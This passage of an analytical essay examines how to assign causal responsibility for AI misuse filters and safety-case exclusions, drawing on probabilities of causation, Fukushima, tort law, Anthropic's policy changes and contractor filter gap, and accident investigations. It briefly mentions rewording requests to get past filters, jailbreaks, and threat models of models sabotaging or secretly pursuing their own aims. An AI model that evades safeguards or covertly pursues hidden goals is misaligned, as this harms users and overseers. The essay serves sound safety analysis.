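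Using what the developer should have known also prevents it from earning credit by being overconfident. If its tests showed that the filter recognises only 60% of malware requests, the developer's expected responsibility for stopping the next one in the outage example is about 0.59, regardless of how good it believed the filter was.

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the alternatives a person had out of the calculation, though both matter for moral judgements. A developer with a credit of 0.99, for example, might still have rejected a much better filter to save money.

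### How often did the filter matter?

An evaluator usually can't trace every request, but may know how often harm occurs with and without the filter. Suppose a randomised trial finds that harm follows 8% of misuse attempts without the filter and 2% with it. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show what an evaluator can infer about individual cases from such figures, using two measures that Pearl defined in 1999.

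The probability of necessity applies to attempts that did harm when there was no filter. It is the chance that a filter would have prevented the harm. The probability of sufficiency applies to attempts that were harmless when the filter was on, and is the chance that they would have done harm without it. (The names make sense if the "cause" is the lack of a filter. They describe whether that lack was necessary for the harm, or would have been sufficient to produce it.)

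Both measures depend on how each attempt would have gone with and without the filter. Out of 1,000 attempts, 80 must be harmful without the filter and 20 with it, but several combinations of individual outcomes fit those totals.

| Kind of attempt | If the filter never causes harm | If it causes as much harm as the data allow |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful with or without the filter | 20 | 0 |
| Harmful only without the filter | 60 | 80 |
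| Harmful only with the filter | 0 | 20 |
| Harmless with or without the filter | 920 | 900 |

If the filter never causes harm, the 20 attempts that do harm despite it would also have done harm without it. That leaves 60 of the 80 for the filter to prevent. The probability of necessity is

60 / 80 = 75%.

With the filter on, 980 attempts are harmless, and 60 of them would have done harm without it. The probability of sufficiency is

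60 / 980 ≈ 6.1%.

A victim who wants to know whether a filter would have saved them needs the 75% figure, while a developer who wants credit for a harmless attempt needs the 6.1% figure. The developer's figure is low because 92% of attempts would have failed even without the filter.

A filter can also cause harm. For example, a clumsy misuser who would have got broken code without the filter might reword the request after a refusal, get past the filter and receive working malware. Let c be the number of attempts out of 1,000 that are harmful only with the filter. Then 20 − c are harmful either way, and the filter prevents harm in 80 − (20 − c), or 60 + c. Since c can't exceed 20, the probability of necessity lies between 60/80 and 80/80, or 75% and 100%. The probability of sufficiency lies between 60/980 and 80/980, or about 6.1% and 8.2%.

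A filter that sometimes causes harm can get more credit, because the trial fixes the overall harm at 2% and every harm the filter causes must be offset by another that it prevents.

The bounds narrow if the evaluator knows more about how the filter works. If a study of reworded requests shows that c is at most 5, the probability of necessity can't exceed 65/80, or about 81%. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops a general method for using partial causal knowledge to narrow such bounds.

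Courts have often required that an exposure at least double the risk of an injury before holding someone responsible. Tian and Pearl show that this test is a cautious version of "more probable than not", because if the risk more than doubles, the probability of necessity is above 50%. Leaving the filter off quadruples the risk, which is well above the threshold.

These calculations assume that chance, or something like it, decided which attempts met the filter. If customers chose for themselves, the evaluator needs a trial as well as ordinary records. Tian and Pearl illustrate the value of combining them with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a trial, 1.6% of patients die with the drug and 1.4% without it, which suggests that the drug is to blame for only an eighth of the deaths among people taking it. Outside the trial, 1,000 patients choose the drug and 2 of them die, while 1,000 refuse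 it and 28 die. At the trial's 1.4% death rate, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken the drug. All 28 of those deaths occurred among the patients who refused it. So, leaving chance variation aside, both patients who died after choosing the drug would have survived without it, and the probability of necessity is 100%.

Outside events affect the two measures differently. Suppose random outages kill half of all attempts before they reach the model. Harm then follows 4% of attempts without the filter and 1% with it. The probability of necessity is still 75%, but the probability of sufficiency falls to 3/99, or about 3%. The filter works as well as before but deserves about half as much credit for each harmless attempt, because outages now account for many of them.

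These are averages, so they shouldn't override better evidence about a particular request. If the logs show that the outage stopped the request, the chance that the filter prevented the harm is zero. Tian and Pearl note that both measures are too crude when the result depends on the steps in between.

### Who chooses the variables?

A serious objection to all of these methods is that the verdict depends on what the modeller includes. The outage example can give the filter any of three degrees of responsibility:

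| What the model includes | Filter | Outage |
|---|---|---|
| Only the filter | 1 | Not in the model |
| The filter and the outage | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The filter, the outage and which of them stopped the request | 0 | 1 |

Even an honest developer who never thought of outages would use the model with only the filter and give itself full credit. As Halpern notes, if a model has no variable for smoking, nobody can use it to conclude that smoking caused a patient's cancer.

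A dishonest modeller has even more freedom. In the example with two blocks, suppose the developer adds a variable Q, which is 1 only if the provider refuses the request and the filter doesn't, and writes

S = max(F, Q).

With Q added, the model predicts the same result as the original equation for every combination of refusals. But Q was actually 0, and holding it there makes the filter decisive, so the filter now gets a responsibility of 1 and the provider's block gets 0. Halpern discusses a forest fire with the same structure and considers this a strength of the 2015 definition, because the added variable shows what the modeller cares about. That defence is weak if the modeller stands to gain credit from the choice of variable.

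In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl accept that the choice of variables is subjective and depends partly on the model's purpose. Halpern and Hitchcock, in *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2010), conclude that modellers must justify their choices and that the field needs much better principles for making them. *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) warns that people can abuse the choice of variables.

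In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) define harm by combining causation with a default, so judging harm also requires choosing how well off a person has to be to count as unharmed. Suppose the outage also cut off honest customers for an hour. It caused their loss of service, but whether it harmed them may depend on whether the default is uninterrupted service or the 99% uptime their contract promised. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) objects that this definition is too permissive, partly because an evaluator can choose any contingency that makes an action harmful.

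Halpern's main reply is that people who disagree about causes usually disagree about how the world works, and that writing their models as equations forces them to argue about that openly. The reply is persuasive when they can check the facts. The developer's Q makes sense only if the provider's block had nothing left to stop once the filter had refused the request. Logs showing that the filter ran first would support that model, while logs showing that the two checks ran at the same time would undermine it. Investigators could also replay the request without the outage to confirm that the filter would have blocked it.

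The reply is weaker when the dispute is about values, such as which scenarios are too strange to consider. Halpern suggests ranking scenarios by how normal they are, using frequency, law and custom, but admits that this gives the modeller even more freedom. In that case, an evaluator can try every reasonable model and report whether the verdict changes. For example, excluding strange scenarios leaves the filter's responsibility at 0 but changes the outage's responsibility from 1.

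When nobody modelled an outside event, it is best to judge causation and credit using different information. To determine what stopped the request, the evaluator should add the outage to the model once anyone discovers it, because the developer's failure to think of it doesn't change what happened. To decide how much credit the developer deserves, the evaluator should include the outage only to the extent that the developer knew or should have known about the risk. The filter can then have a responsibility of 0 while its developer gets nearly full credit.

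This doesn't help if the event left no trace. If the outage also wiped the logs, an investigator might find only a failed request and a working filter, and couldn't tell whether the filter's responsibility was 0 or 1.

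## When does an event outside the scope excuse a failure?

The filter's safety case excluded theft of the model. Suppose a thief steals the model and sells it to a criminal, who uses it to write malware that shuts down a hospital's computers. The developer can truthfully say that the filter had no chance to stop this malware. But the hospital can still ask whether the developer should have been running a business on a model it couldn't protect.

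### Why developers leave hazards out

No safety argument can cover everything, so engineers usually choose a set of worst cases, called design basis events, and design the system to survive them. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, give the example of the largest credible tsunami. A plant that survives the worst case should survive anything milder, so engineers don't have to study every possible wave. But their safety argument doesn't cover a wave larger than the one they chose.

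A limited claim is also easier to check. If the developer claims that its filter blocks 95% of plainly worded malware requests in English, a tester can check that in an afternoon, but there is no clear test for a claim that the filter makes the model safe. Stated exclusions also show readers which hazards the argument doesn't cover. If a regulator punished developers for every exclusion they disclosed, developers would soon stop disclosing them, even though the hazards remained.

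Some hazards are also someone else's responsibility. A customer can easily stop strangers from using its account by keeping its password secret, while the developer could hardly prevent this misuse without watching everything the customer does. The developer of a general-purpose model may not even know what the hazards are. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that hazards lie in the environment where people use a system, so the companies that build products on a model have to do much of the hazard analysis themselves.

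### What an exclusion can hide

These are good reasons for having exclusions, but they don't show that any particular exclusion is small. Suppose a developer claims a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm per year within the scope of its safety case. Its key assumption has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in any year, and if it fails, harm follows one time in ten. The total yearly risk is

(99/100 × 1/10,000) + (1/100 × 1/10) ≈ 11/10,000.

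Making the system perfectly safe within the scope would only reduce the total from 11 in 10,000 to 10, while halving the chance that the assumption fails would reduce it to 6. If outsiders judge a developer only on its stated claim, the developer has a reason to spend its money on the first improvement, even though the second is more useful.

The assumption would have to fail no more than once in 1,000 years to keep the risk from outside the scope no larger than the 1 in 10,000 inside it. Even that may not be enough, because most safety cases rest on many assumptions. If there are 20 independent assumptions, each fails once in 1,000 years, and one failure in ten leads to harm, the risk from outside the scope is about 20 in 10,000.

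The problem gets worse when several organisations share a system. Suppose a developer supplies a model, a cloud company hosts it and a hospital connects it to patient records, and each has a safety case that claims a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. The developer excludes hosting mistakes, the cloud company excludes whatever its customers connect, and the hospital assumes that its suppliers have checked the connection. If a badly configured connection causes harm once in 500 years, which is a yearly risk of 20 in 10,000, patients face a total yearly risk of about 23 in 10,000, even though all three safety cases may be correct. Anthropic's open test network similarly resulted from a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner.

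Bloomfield and Rushby think that drawing the boundaries of a safety analysis too narrowly is itself a cause of failure. They want analysts to include the people who use a system and the way its owner distributes updates, and they mention the CrowdStrike crash of 2024, in which a faulty update to security software disabled millions of computers. They also report that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that the software met its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that didn't deal with all the hazards. Before the two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, for example, engineers had not dealt with the danger that a single faulty sensor could cause the plane's nose to be pushed down. If they are right, software failures in aviation, which has perhaps the best record in software safety, have come mainly from hazards that analysts left out.

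Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision somebody has already made. Exclusions make this easy because an author who can't answer an objection can move it outside the scope, which makes the remaining argument look stronger.

### The tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi

On March 11, 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake cut off grid power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Less than an hour later, a tsunami 14 to 15 metres high reached the plant, whose main buildings stood about 10 metres above sea level. The water disabled all but one of the running emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. The plant's owner, TEPCO, described the tsunami as *soteigai*, which means "outside what was assumed".

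That was literally true. When TEPCO applied to build the plant in the 1960s, it used a design height of 3.1 metres, based on waves that had crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960. It raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009.

TEPCO also had warnings that these figures were too low. In 2002 a government earthquake research body concluded that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8 could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, including off Fukushima. In 2008 TEPCO's own engineers calculated that the tsunami from such an earthquake could reach 15.7 metres at the plant. Managers asked a civil engineering society to study the method further and built no new defences in the meantime. Geologists had also found sand that a tsunami in 869 had carried far inland. TEPCO gave the regulator its 15.7 metre figure on March 7, 2011, four days before the disaster.

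The research body put the chance of such an earthquake at about 6% over 30 years for any one stretch of the trench, or roughly 1 in 500 per year. Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission wanted damage to a reactor core to be no more likely than 1 in 10,000 per year. Many experts doubted the 6%, and TEPCO's calculation may have exaggerated the wave. But even if the real chance of a tsunami above the level of the site was only a tenth of that estimate, or 1 in 5,000 per year, it was twice the commission's goal. TEPCO and the regulator had known since 2006 that water at that level could cut off all power.

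The 1990 version of the commission's design guide also contained an exclusion: designers didn't need to plan for a long loss of all AC power, because operators could expect to repair the power lines or use the emergency generators. That is reasonable if the lines and the generators fail independently. If each then has a 1 in 100 chance of being out of action for a day in a given year, the chance that both fail on the same day is tiny. But an earthquake that brings down the lines can also cause a tsunami that floods the generators, so the two chances can't be multiplied. The exclusion was therefore most likely to matter in the kind of disaster that Japan should have expected.

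In 2012, a commission of inquiry set up by Japan's parliament called the Fukushima accident "a profoundly manmade disaster" that people could and should have foreseen and prevented. It blamed the plant's operator, TEPCO, as well as the regulators and the ministry that promoted nuclear power. It also accused TEPCO of blaming the tsunami too quickly to avoid responsibility, since nobody had ruled out earlier damage from the earthquake. In its Director General's 2015 report, the International Atomic Energy Agency found no sign that the shaking had damaged the plant's main safety features, but it agreed that the preparations had been poor. The agency thought a major factor was the widespread assumption in Japan that nuclear plants were so safe that an accident on this scale was unthinkable. It also found that nobody had systematically reassessed the plant's vulnerability to outside hazards during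 its lifetime.

Japan's Supreme Court reached a different result on the narrower question of whether the state had to compensate evacuees for failing to order TEPCO to act. In June 2022 it ruled three to one that the state did not. The majority reasoned that, if ordered to act, TEPCO would have built a sea wall based on the 2008 calculation, and that the real tsunami would have flooded the plant anyway because it was larger and came from a wider range of directions. The dissenting judge thought TEPCO could also have made the buildings watertight.

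The dissent seems stronger on this point, because a wall was not the only option. At the Tokai plant further south, the owner had recently raised the wall around its seawater pumps after the local government published a new tsunami estimate. The tsunami reached about 5.4 metres there and would have gone over the old wall. Water still got in through a part that workers hadn't finished sealing and flooded one pump, but two of the three emergency generators kept running and the reactor cooled down safely.

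The majority's reasoning can still be correct in other cases. A company may be careless about a hazard, but the event that follows may be so extreme that proper care would have made no difference. The company is then excused for the damage but is still at fault for being careless.

### Intervening causes in law

Courts have dealt for centuries with defendants who blame a later event for the harm. Lawyers call such an event an intervening cause if it contributed to the harm, and a superseding cause if it also relieves the defendant of liability. To decide whether it does, judges usually ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the event and whether the harm came from the risk that made the defendant's conduct careless.

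In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a contractor had dug up a street and protected the site with little more than a wooden barricade and a flagman. A driver who had failed to take his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and drove into the site, where his car hit a worker. The contractor argued that the driver's negligence was a superseding cause. New York's highest court disagreed, reasoning that a careful contractor puts up barriers because cars may come off the road, and it did not matter why this one did.

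Deliberate crimes can fall under the same rule. In the English case *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator went out to buy wallpaper and left his client's front door unlocked. A thief walked in and stole her jewellery. The decorator had to pay, because the point of locking a door is to keep thieves out.

In an example from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a hunter hands a loaded gun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. The hunter was careless, and the toe wouldn't have broken if he had kept the gun. But he isn't liable for the injury, because it didn't come from the risk that made his act careless, which was that the child might shoot somebody. Dropping a heavy vase would have done the same damage to the toe.

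Foreseeability alone would be a poor test because the answer depends on how a lawyer describes the event. Anybody could have predicted that a car would leave the road, but not that a driver with epilepsy would be on that street without his medicine. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh left a manhole open with paraffin lamps around it, and an eight-year-old boy knocked a lamp in and caused an explosion. The House of Lords accepted that nobody could have foreseen an explosion, but held the defendants liable because they could have foreseen that a child playing with the lamps might get burned.

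Misusers of every kind try to disguise what they want, so the filter should be able to cope with disguised requests, just as a barricade should be able to stop a car. If the filter's developer argues that it couldn't have known a criminal forum would publish a guide to disguising requests in week three, it is describing the event too narrowly.

The law has limits as a model for judging safeguards. Judges decide who should pay, which depends partly on who can afford to and who has insurance, and they normally consider an intervening cause only after finding that the defendant was careless. An evaluator may only want to know whether to keep the filter. But the idea that an event is no excuse if the precaution was meant to guard against it works equally well outside a courtroom.

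### Insiders and contractors at Anthropic

AI companies set exclusions in their safety frameworks as well as in individual safety cases. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) logs a past change to the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of protections against model theft. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic widened the standard's exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state. Eight days later, it activated the ASL-3 protections for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

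Anthropic relaxed a standard just before it had to meet it. The timing doesn't look good, but the company gave reasons, which many exclusions lack. The standard was mainly meant to address the danger that a model might help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic argued that this danger arises when large numbers of users have access to an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past the safeguards on almost any request, is more likely to give them that access than theft is. It added that only a relatively small number of employees might be able to steal the model.

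The argument is incomplete because a single employee who steals a model can post it online, where anyone can download it and use it without safeguards. The risk is the chance that any employee does this multiplied by the harm that would follow, and having few potential thieves doesn't make that harm small. Anthropic may have had evidence that the chance was very low, but the log doesn't include any.

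In 2026 it emerged that Anthropic's biological filters hadn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. People on these platforms could use the unfiltered models without jailbreaking or stealing them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had this access. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less skilled of the attackers that Anthropic worries about. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging.

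Anthropic had a Claude model search the raw transcripts, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, so the gap probably did no harm. But Anthropic had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk in its February 2026 risk report. The company has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from very low to low, and it now thinks it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about.

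The May 2025 exclusion doesn't cover this failure, because the contractors didn't steal anything. Anthropic also can't excuse the failure by saying it never thought of the platforms, since it had itself identified many people with an unguarded model as the main danger. It hasn't tried to, and its disclosure is why outsiders can discuss the problem.

Anthropic's current framework addresses insiders again, but at a higher level of capability. For AI that can automate research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious employees with the most access, including the chief executive, could not use the AI to do catastrophic harm. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it if other developers do not.

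Anthropic's risk reports have exclusions too. Its report on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 left out threats in which deliberate harm by humans plays a central role. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) is a mostly favourable review of the August 2026 report, but thezvi finds it odd that Anthropic still doesn't treat cyberattacks as one of its core threats. The August report's section on misalignment also excludes honest mistakes and careless code. thezvi thinks recent incidents at OpenAI show why this exclusion is a problem, since much of the damage there was a by-product of models pursuing their tasks.

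The August report lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe, and Anthropic argues that this list is sufficient. thezvi accepts that the list is useful but not that it is complete. If a developer names eight dangers and builds defences against them, its success is weak evidence that it could handle a ninth. An outsider could provide a better test by thinking of new dangers after Anthropic had finalised its defences.

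### When a rival drops its safeguards

OpenAI wrote in its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

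The argument for excusing a failure is that a safeguard prevents little harm if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. Suppose criminals commit 100 crimes a month with a rival's unguarded model and 10 with the developer's guarded one. The developer then drops its safeguards, and criminals commit 60 crimes a month with its model. If 35 of the 50 additional crimes would otherwise have been committed with the rival's model, dropping the safeguards added only 15 crimes a month. That increase may be acceptable if the safeguards also blocked a lot of valuable medical research.

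But four other developers could make the same argument. If each of the five adds 15 crimes a month, the public suffers 75 more, and every developer can truthfully say its own share was small. OpenAI's conditions partly guard against this, though its own staff would decide whether the company had met them.

Anthropic gave a related reason when it rewrote its policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It stopped promising to reduce its own risks to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. In return, it must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risks from other companies' models. If a comparison with rivals plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust that oversees the company must approve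 the risk report.

Reporting the absolute risk helps guard against bad excuses. A rival's launch may justify relaxing a filter, but it doesn't make the resulting misuse harder to foresee. A developer that relaxes its filter because criminals have become better equipped should expect them to try to misuse its model.

### What RobotCorp relies on

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tried out their methods on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, which makes robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write code for its robots. In its draft safety case, the company aims to show that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm includes any death and any loss of more than $10 million.

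RobotCorp lists the things its safety case relies on but doesn't assure, including the Gemini model as Google supplies it, the internet, RobotCorp's other departments, laws and regulations, and the person who makes the decision. Writing such a list is good practice because readers can then ask what would happen if each item failed.

The company then divides up its allowance of risk:

| Source of harm | Share of the allowance | Where RobotCorp argues the point |
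|---|---|---|
| People using the agent maliciously | 1 in 20,000 | A separate safety case |
| Mistakes by the agent | 1 in 40,000 | A separate safety case |
| The agent secretly pursuing its own aims | 1 in 40,000 | This safety case |

Three quarters of the allowance therefore depends on safety cases that Barrett and colleagues didn't write, because those cases fell outside the project. The overall claim still covers all three sources of risk, so the work left out of the project is not quite excluded from the claim. Somebody else has to justify the rest of the allowance. If nobody writes the other safety cases, a reader can't use the 1 in 10,000 figure.

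The draft also assigns the entire 1 in 40,000 allowance for the agent's secret aims to harm that reaches people through the robots' code. That leaves nothing for harm the agent might do directly to RobotCorp's own systems, though the split between the two is still unsettled. Many safety cases with several authors might fail the simple check of adding up the allowances.

Some harms don't fit the table. RobotCorp assigns any event with several causes to the row for its main cause, but nobody has tested this rule. When Barrett and colleagues compared the draft with British government guidance on disloyal employees, they noticed that it left out cases where an AI influences staff or helps an outsider get into the company's systems. They admit that in a real project, sending all misuse to a separate safety case might have been a mistake.

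RobotCorp's hardest problem comes from its supplier, Google DeepMind. The published safety case for Gemini 2.5 concerns use inside Google and relies on Google's own staff and systems to monitor the model. RobotCorp can't buy monitoring by those staff along with the model. The safety case is also about severe harm, which reviewers took to mean losses above $1 billion. That is a hundred times RobotCorp's limit, so a loss well below the safety case's threshold could still bankrupt RobotCorp.

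Barrett and colleagues recommend that AI developers give customers a safety case for the model as a component, with a list of the conditions each customer has to maintain. Railway and car manufacturers already get such lists from their suppliers. Feakins and colleagues are wary of dividing a safety case into pieces, because dangers can arise from how the pieces interact. The two views are compatible as long as somebody is responsible for the whole safety case. Here that would have to be RobotCorp, since only it knows what its robots can do to a person standing next to them.

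### Testing an excuse

An evaluator can start by checking whether the developer named the event before it happened. If the hazard was in the original safety case, customers, regulators and insurers had a chance to object or protect themselves. But naming a hazard doesn't make it less dangerous, and it does little to help people who never saw the warning. The hospital in the example above wasn't a customer and had no reason to read the filter's safety case.

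If the developer didn't name the event, it may still have an excuse if it couldn't have foreseen the event at a reasonable cost. Under a formula the American judge Learned Hand gave in 1947, a precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a power cut lets requests bypass the filter and causes $1 million of harm. The expected loss is $50,000 a year. If engineers could have found and fixed the fault by spending $20,000 a year on restart drills, "nobody thought of it" is a poor excuse. It would be a much better excuse if the drills cost $500,000 a year.

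A developer may also say that managing the hazard was someone else's job. This is a good answer only if that person or organisation had accepted the job and was able to do it. Terms of service that make customers responsible for misuse by their staff are reasonable if customers can see what their staff are asking the model. If only the developer can see the requests, the developer has assigned the hazard to customers who can't manage it.

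The event also has to be rare enough for the developer's claim. An evaluator can check this by multiplying the chance of the event by the chance that harm follows, then comparing the result with the claimed risk. If the claimed risk is 1 in 10,000 per year and the event leads to harm one time in ten, an event expected once in 100 years contributes ten times the claimed risk, which is too much to leave out, while one expected once in 100,000 years contributes only a hundredth of it. At Fukushima, TEPCO could have made this comparison with figures it already had.

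Finally, the event must not be something the safeguard was meant to handle. The forum's guide fails this test, since a misuse filter is supposed to handle disguised requests. The surge doesn't refute a claim limited to ordinary levels of attack, but it also doesn't excuse the 40 incidents that the filter let through. This test is the hardest to satisfy by careful drafting, because a safeguard's purpose is usually obvious whatever its developer wrote about it.

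An outside event may excuse the start of a failure but not the rest of it. Bloomfield and Rushby want engineers to plan for recovery from events beyond the design basis, including threats the engineers knew about but dismissed as incredible. Even if the developer couldn't have foreseen the power cut, it could have installed an alarm that goes off whenever requests bypass the filter for more than a minute. If it didn't, it is responsible for most of the hours in which nobody noticed the bypass.

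The theft of the model meets some of these tests and fails others. The developer named theft in advance, and theft is different from what the filter was for, so the hospital's losses don't count against the filter. But criminals and governments had obvious reasons to want the model, so the developer could easily have foreseen an attempt to steal it. If its security team had taken responsibility for preventing theft, and had written its own argument with evidence that a successful theft was very unlikely, the developer may have been reasonable as well as unlucky. If all anyone had written about theft was that it was "not covered", the developer has no excuse for the losses, even though they don't count against the filter.

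## How do incident reviews separate a system's faults from its surroundings?

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has to determine the probable cause of each accident it examines, and it usually lists contributing factors too. Both can include faults in a system and events outside it, so a reader who wants to know how much the system was to blame needs to examine how the investigators arrived at them.

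### Probable cause and contributing factors

According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, investigators gather facts, then piece together the sequence of events and draft a report for the board or a senior official to adopt. Deciding which causes are probable and which are contributing is largely a matter of judgement. Historically, the board often named whatever happened just before the accident as the probable cause and listed institutional failures as contributing factors (The Air Current, 2026).

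That has begun to change. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit came off a Boeing 737 Max 9 in flight because four bolts were missing. The board said the probable cause was Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, along with weak enforcement by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

A year later, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failures first in the probable cause: it had put a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failed to review the route regularly. The report then lists the overloaded control tower and the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet as "also causal". The contributing factors include the limits of the collision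 alerts on both aircraft and an unsustainable rate of arrivals. If the board had followed its older habits, it might well have listed the helicopter crew's failure first.

The but-for test can't explain this ranking, because items on all three lists could pass it. NTSB also ranked similar failures differently. It made the FAA's failure to act on recommendations about midair collisions near the airport part of the probable cause, but listed the FAA's failure to adopt earlier NTSB recommendations, including one on equipment that shows pilots nearby aircraft, as a contributing factor. The ranking matters more for blame than for prevention, since NTSB can make safety recommendations about problems that aren't part of the probable cause.

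The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) has a more explicit test. Its *Investigation report terminology* defines a factor as contributing if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened, the consequences would probably have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably not have existed. "Probably" means a likelihood of at least 66%.

The bureau classes a hazard that fails this test but still deserves attention as an "other factor that increased risk". Suppose the misuse filter misses requests in some languages, but the malware that did the damage came from a request in English. The language problem belongs in this class. So does a weakness that may have contributed when the evidence is too thin to tell, so the label doesn't mean that a weakness played no part. Investigators can also record whatever "saved the day" as an "other finding".

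The last part of the test for a contributing factor lets investigators work back one link at a time. ATSB's *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* contrasts this with inquiries into responsibility, which generally relate each factor directly to the accident. Suppose a developer cuts its budget, so staff cancel restart drills. Without drills, nobody finds a fault in the restart order. The fault lets requests bypass the filter, and one of those requests produces malware. If investigators are 80% sure of each of these four links, every link passes the 66% test. But if the links are independent, the chance that the budget cut led to the malware is only

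0.8⁴ ≈ 41%.

A court that required the claim to be more likely true than not would reject it. The safety bureau could still list the budget cut with good reason, because restoring the drills may prevent a different accident.

### Flight 1549

On January 15, 2009, US Airways Flight 1549 hit a flock of large birds soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all thrust, and the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed the Airbus A320 on the Hudson River. All 155 people on board survived, five with serious injuries. The NTSB's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010) gave separate explanations for the loss of thrust, the damage to the fuselage and the survival of everyone aboard.

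The birds were the probable cause of the accident. Each engine had taken in at least two, weighing about eight pounds each, well beyond what the certification standards covered. The engines had met every rule in force when the FAA certified them, and a later one that didn't apply to them. The accident therefore didn't refute the claim that the engines could withstand the birds used in the tests. The NTSB still criticised the tests for running the fan at full speed, because more of a bird gets into the engine's core when the fan turns more slowly.

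The birds forced the plane into the river, but they were a much weaker excuse for the damage to the fuselage, because the FAA's approval of the A320 was supposed to cover landings on water. The FAA had given that approval without checking whether pilots could achieve the required speed and angle with no engine power. The NTSB thought they were unlikely to manage it, and listed the approval as a factor contributing to the damage, along with the lack of training in water landings and the captain's difficulty in holding his intended speed under an extreme workload.

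On Flight 1549, water poured through a breach in the fuselage into the back of the cabin and made both rear rafts unusable. Planes equipped for long flights over water must carry enough raft space for everyone even if one of the largest rafts is lost, but this requirement doesn't account for a single breach disabling two. The plane had four rafts, each able to hold 55 people when overloaded. Any three could have held 165 people, but the two that remained could hold only 110.

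About 64 people used the front rafts, while about 87 stood on the wings or sat on the slides attached to them. The wings were almost full, so without the rafts many more people would have ended up in the freezing river. The flight wasn't required to carry rafts, and the NTSB called the use of a plane that had them "fortuitous". It credited this separately from the pilots' decisions, the cabin crew's work and how close the rescuers were. Its press release also credited good visibility, calm water and the ferries that picked everyone up within 20 minutes. Deborah Hersman, the board's chair at the time, called the crew's heroism "necessary but not sufficient", according to Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school.

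These lists don't add up to a single score. The captain appears on two of them because his decisions helped save everyone, but his trouble maintaining airspeed contributed to the fuselage damage. The rafts' success is evidence for carrying rafts, not for the rule that would have let the plane fly without them. The NTSB therefore recommended life vests and floating seat cushions on all flights, whatever the route. The FAA had dropped a similar proposal in 2003 because of its cost.

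### Cruise: one accident, two causes

On October 2, 2023, a pedestrian in San Francisco was crossing a street against the signal when a human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph. The impact threw her in front of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her at about 19 mph, ran over her and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later, it started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

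Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators, and hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical causes. In the reports, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, Exponent analysed the first impact and the later movement separately.

| Event | Main cause | Contributing factors | Would a human driver have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|---|
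| First impact | The Nissan threw the pedestrian into the car's path | The software didn't anticipate that she might enter its lane | Probably not |
| Later movement | The software mistook a frontal impact for a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop | The software lost track of her position, and a map error meant it didn't recognise that it could stop where it was | Yes, an attentive driver would have stopped to investigate |

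Neither event would have happened without the Nissan, as Quinn Emanuel wrote of the accident. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, calls this "narrowly true". Other people's mistakes are a normal part of driving, and a robotaxi has to respond to them sensibly. Exponent's table of causes would support the same conclusion for the dragging, since the Nissan explains why the pedestrian was in front of the robotaxi but not why the robotaxi started moving again.

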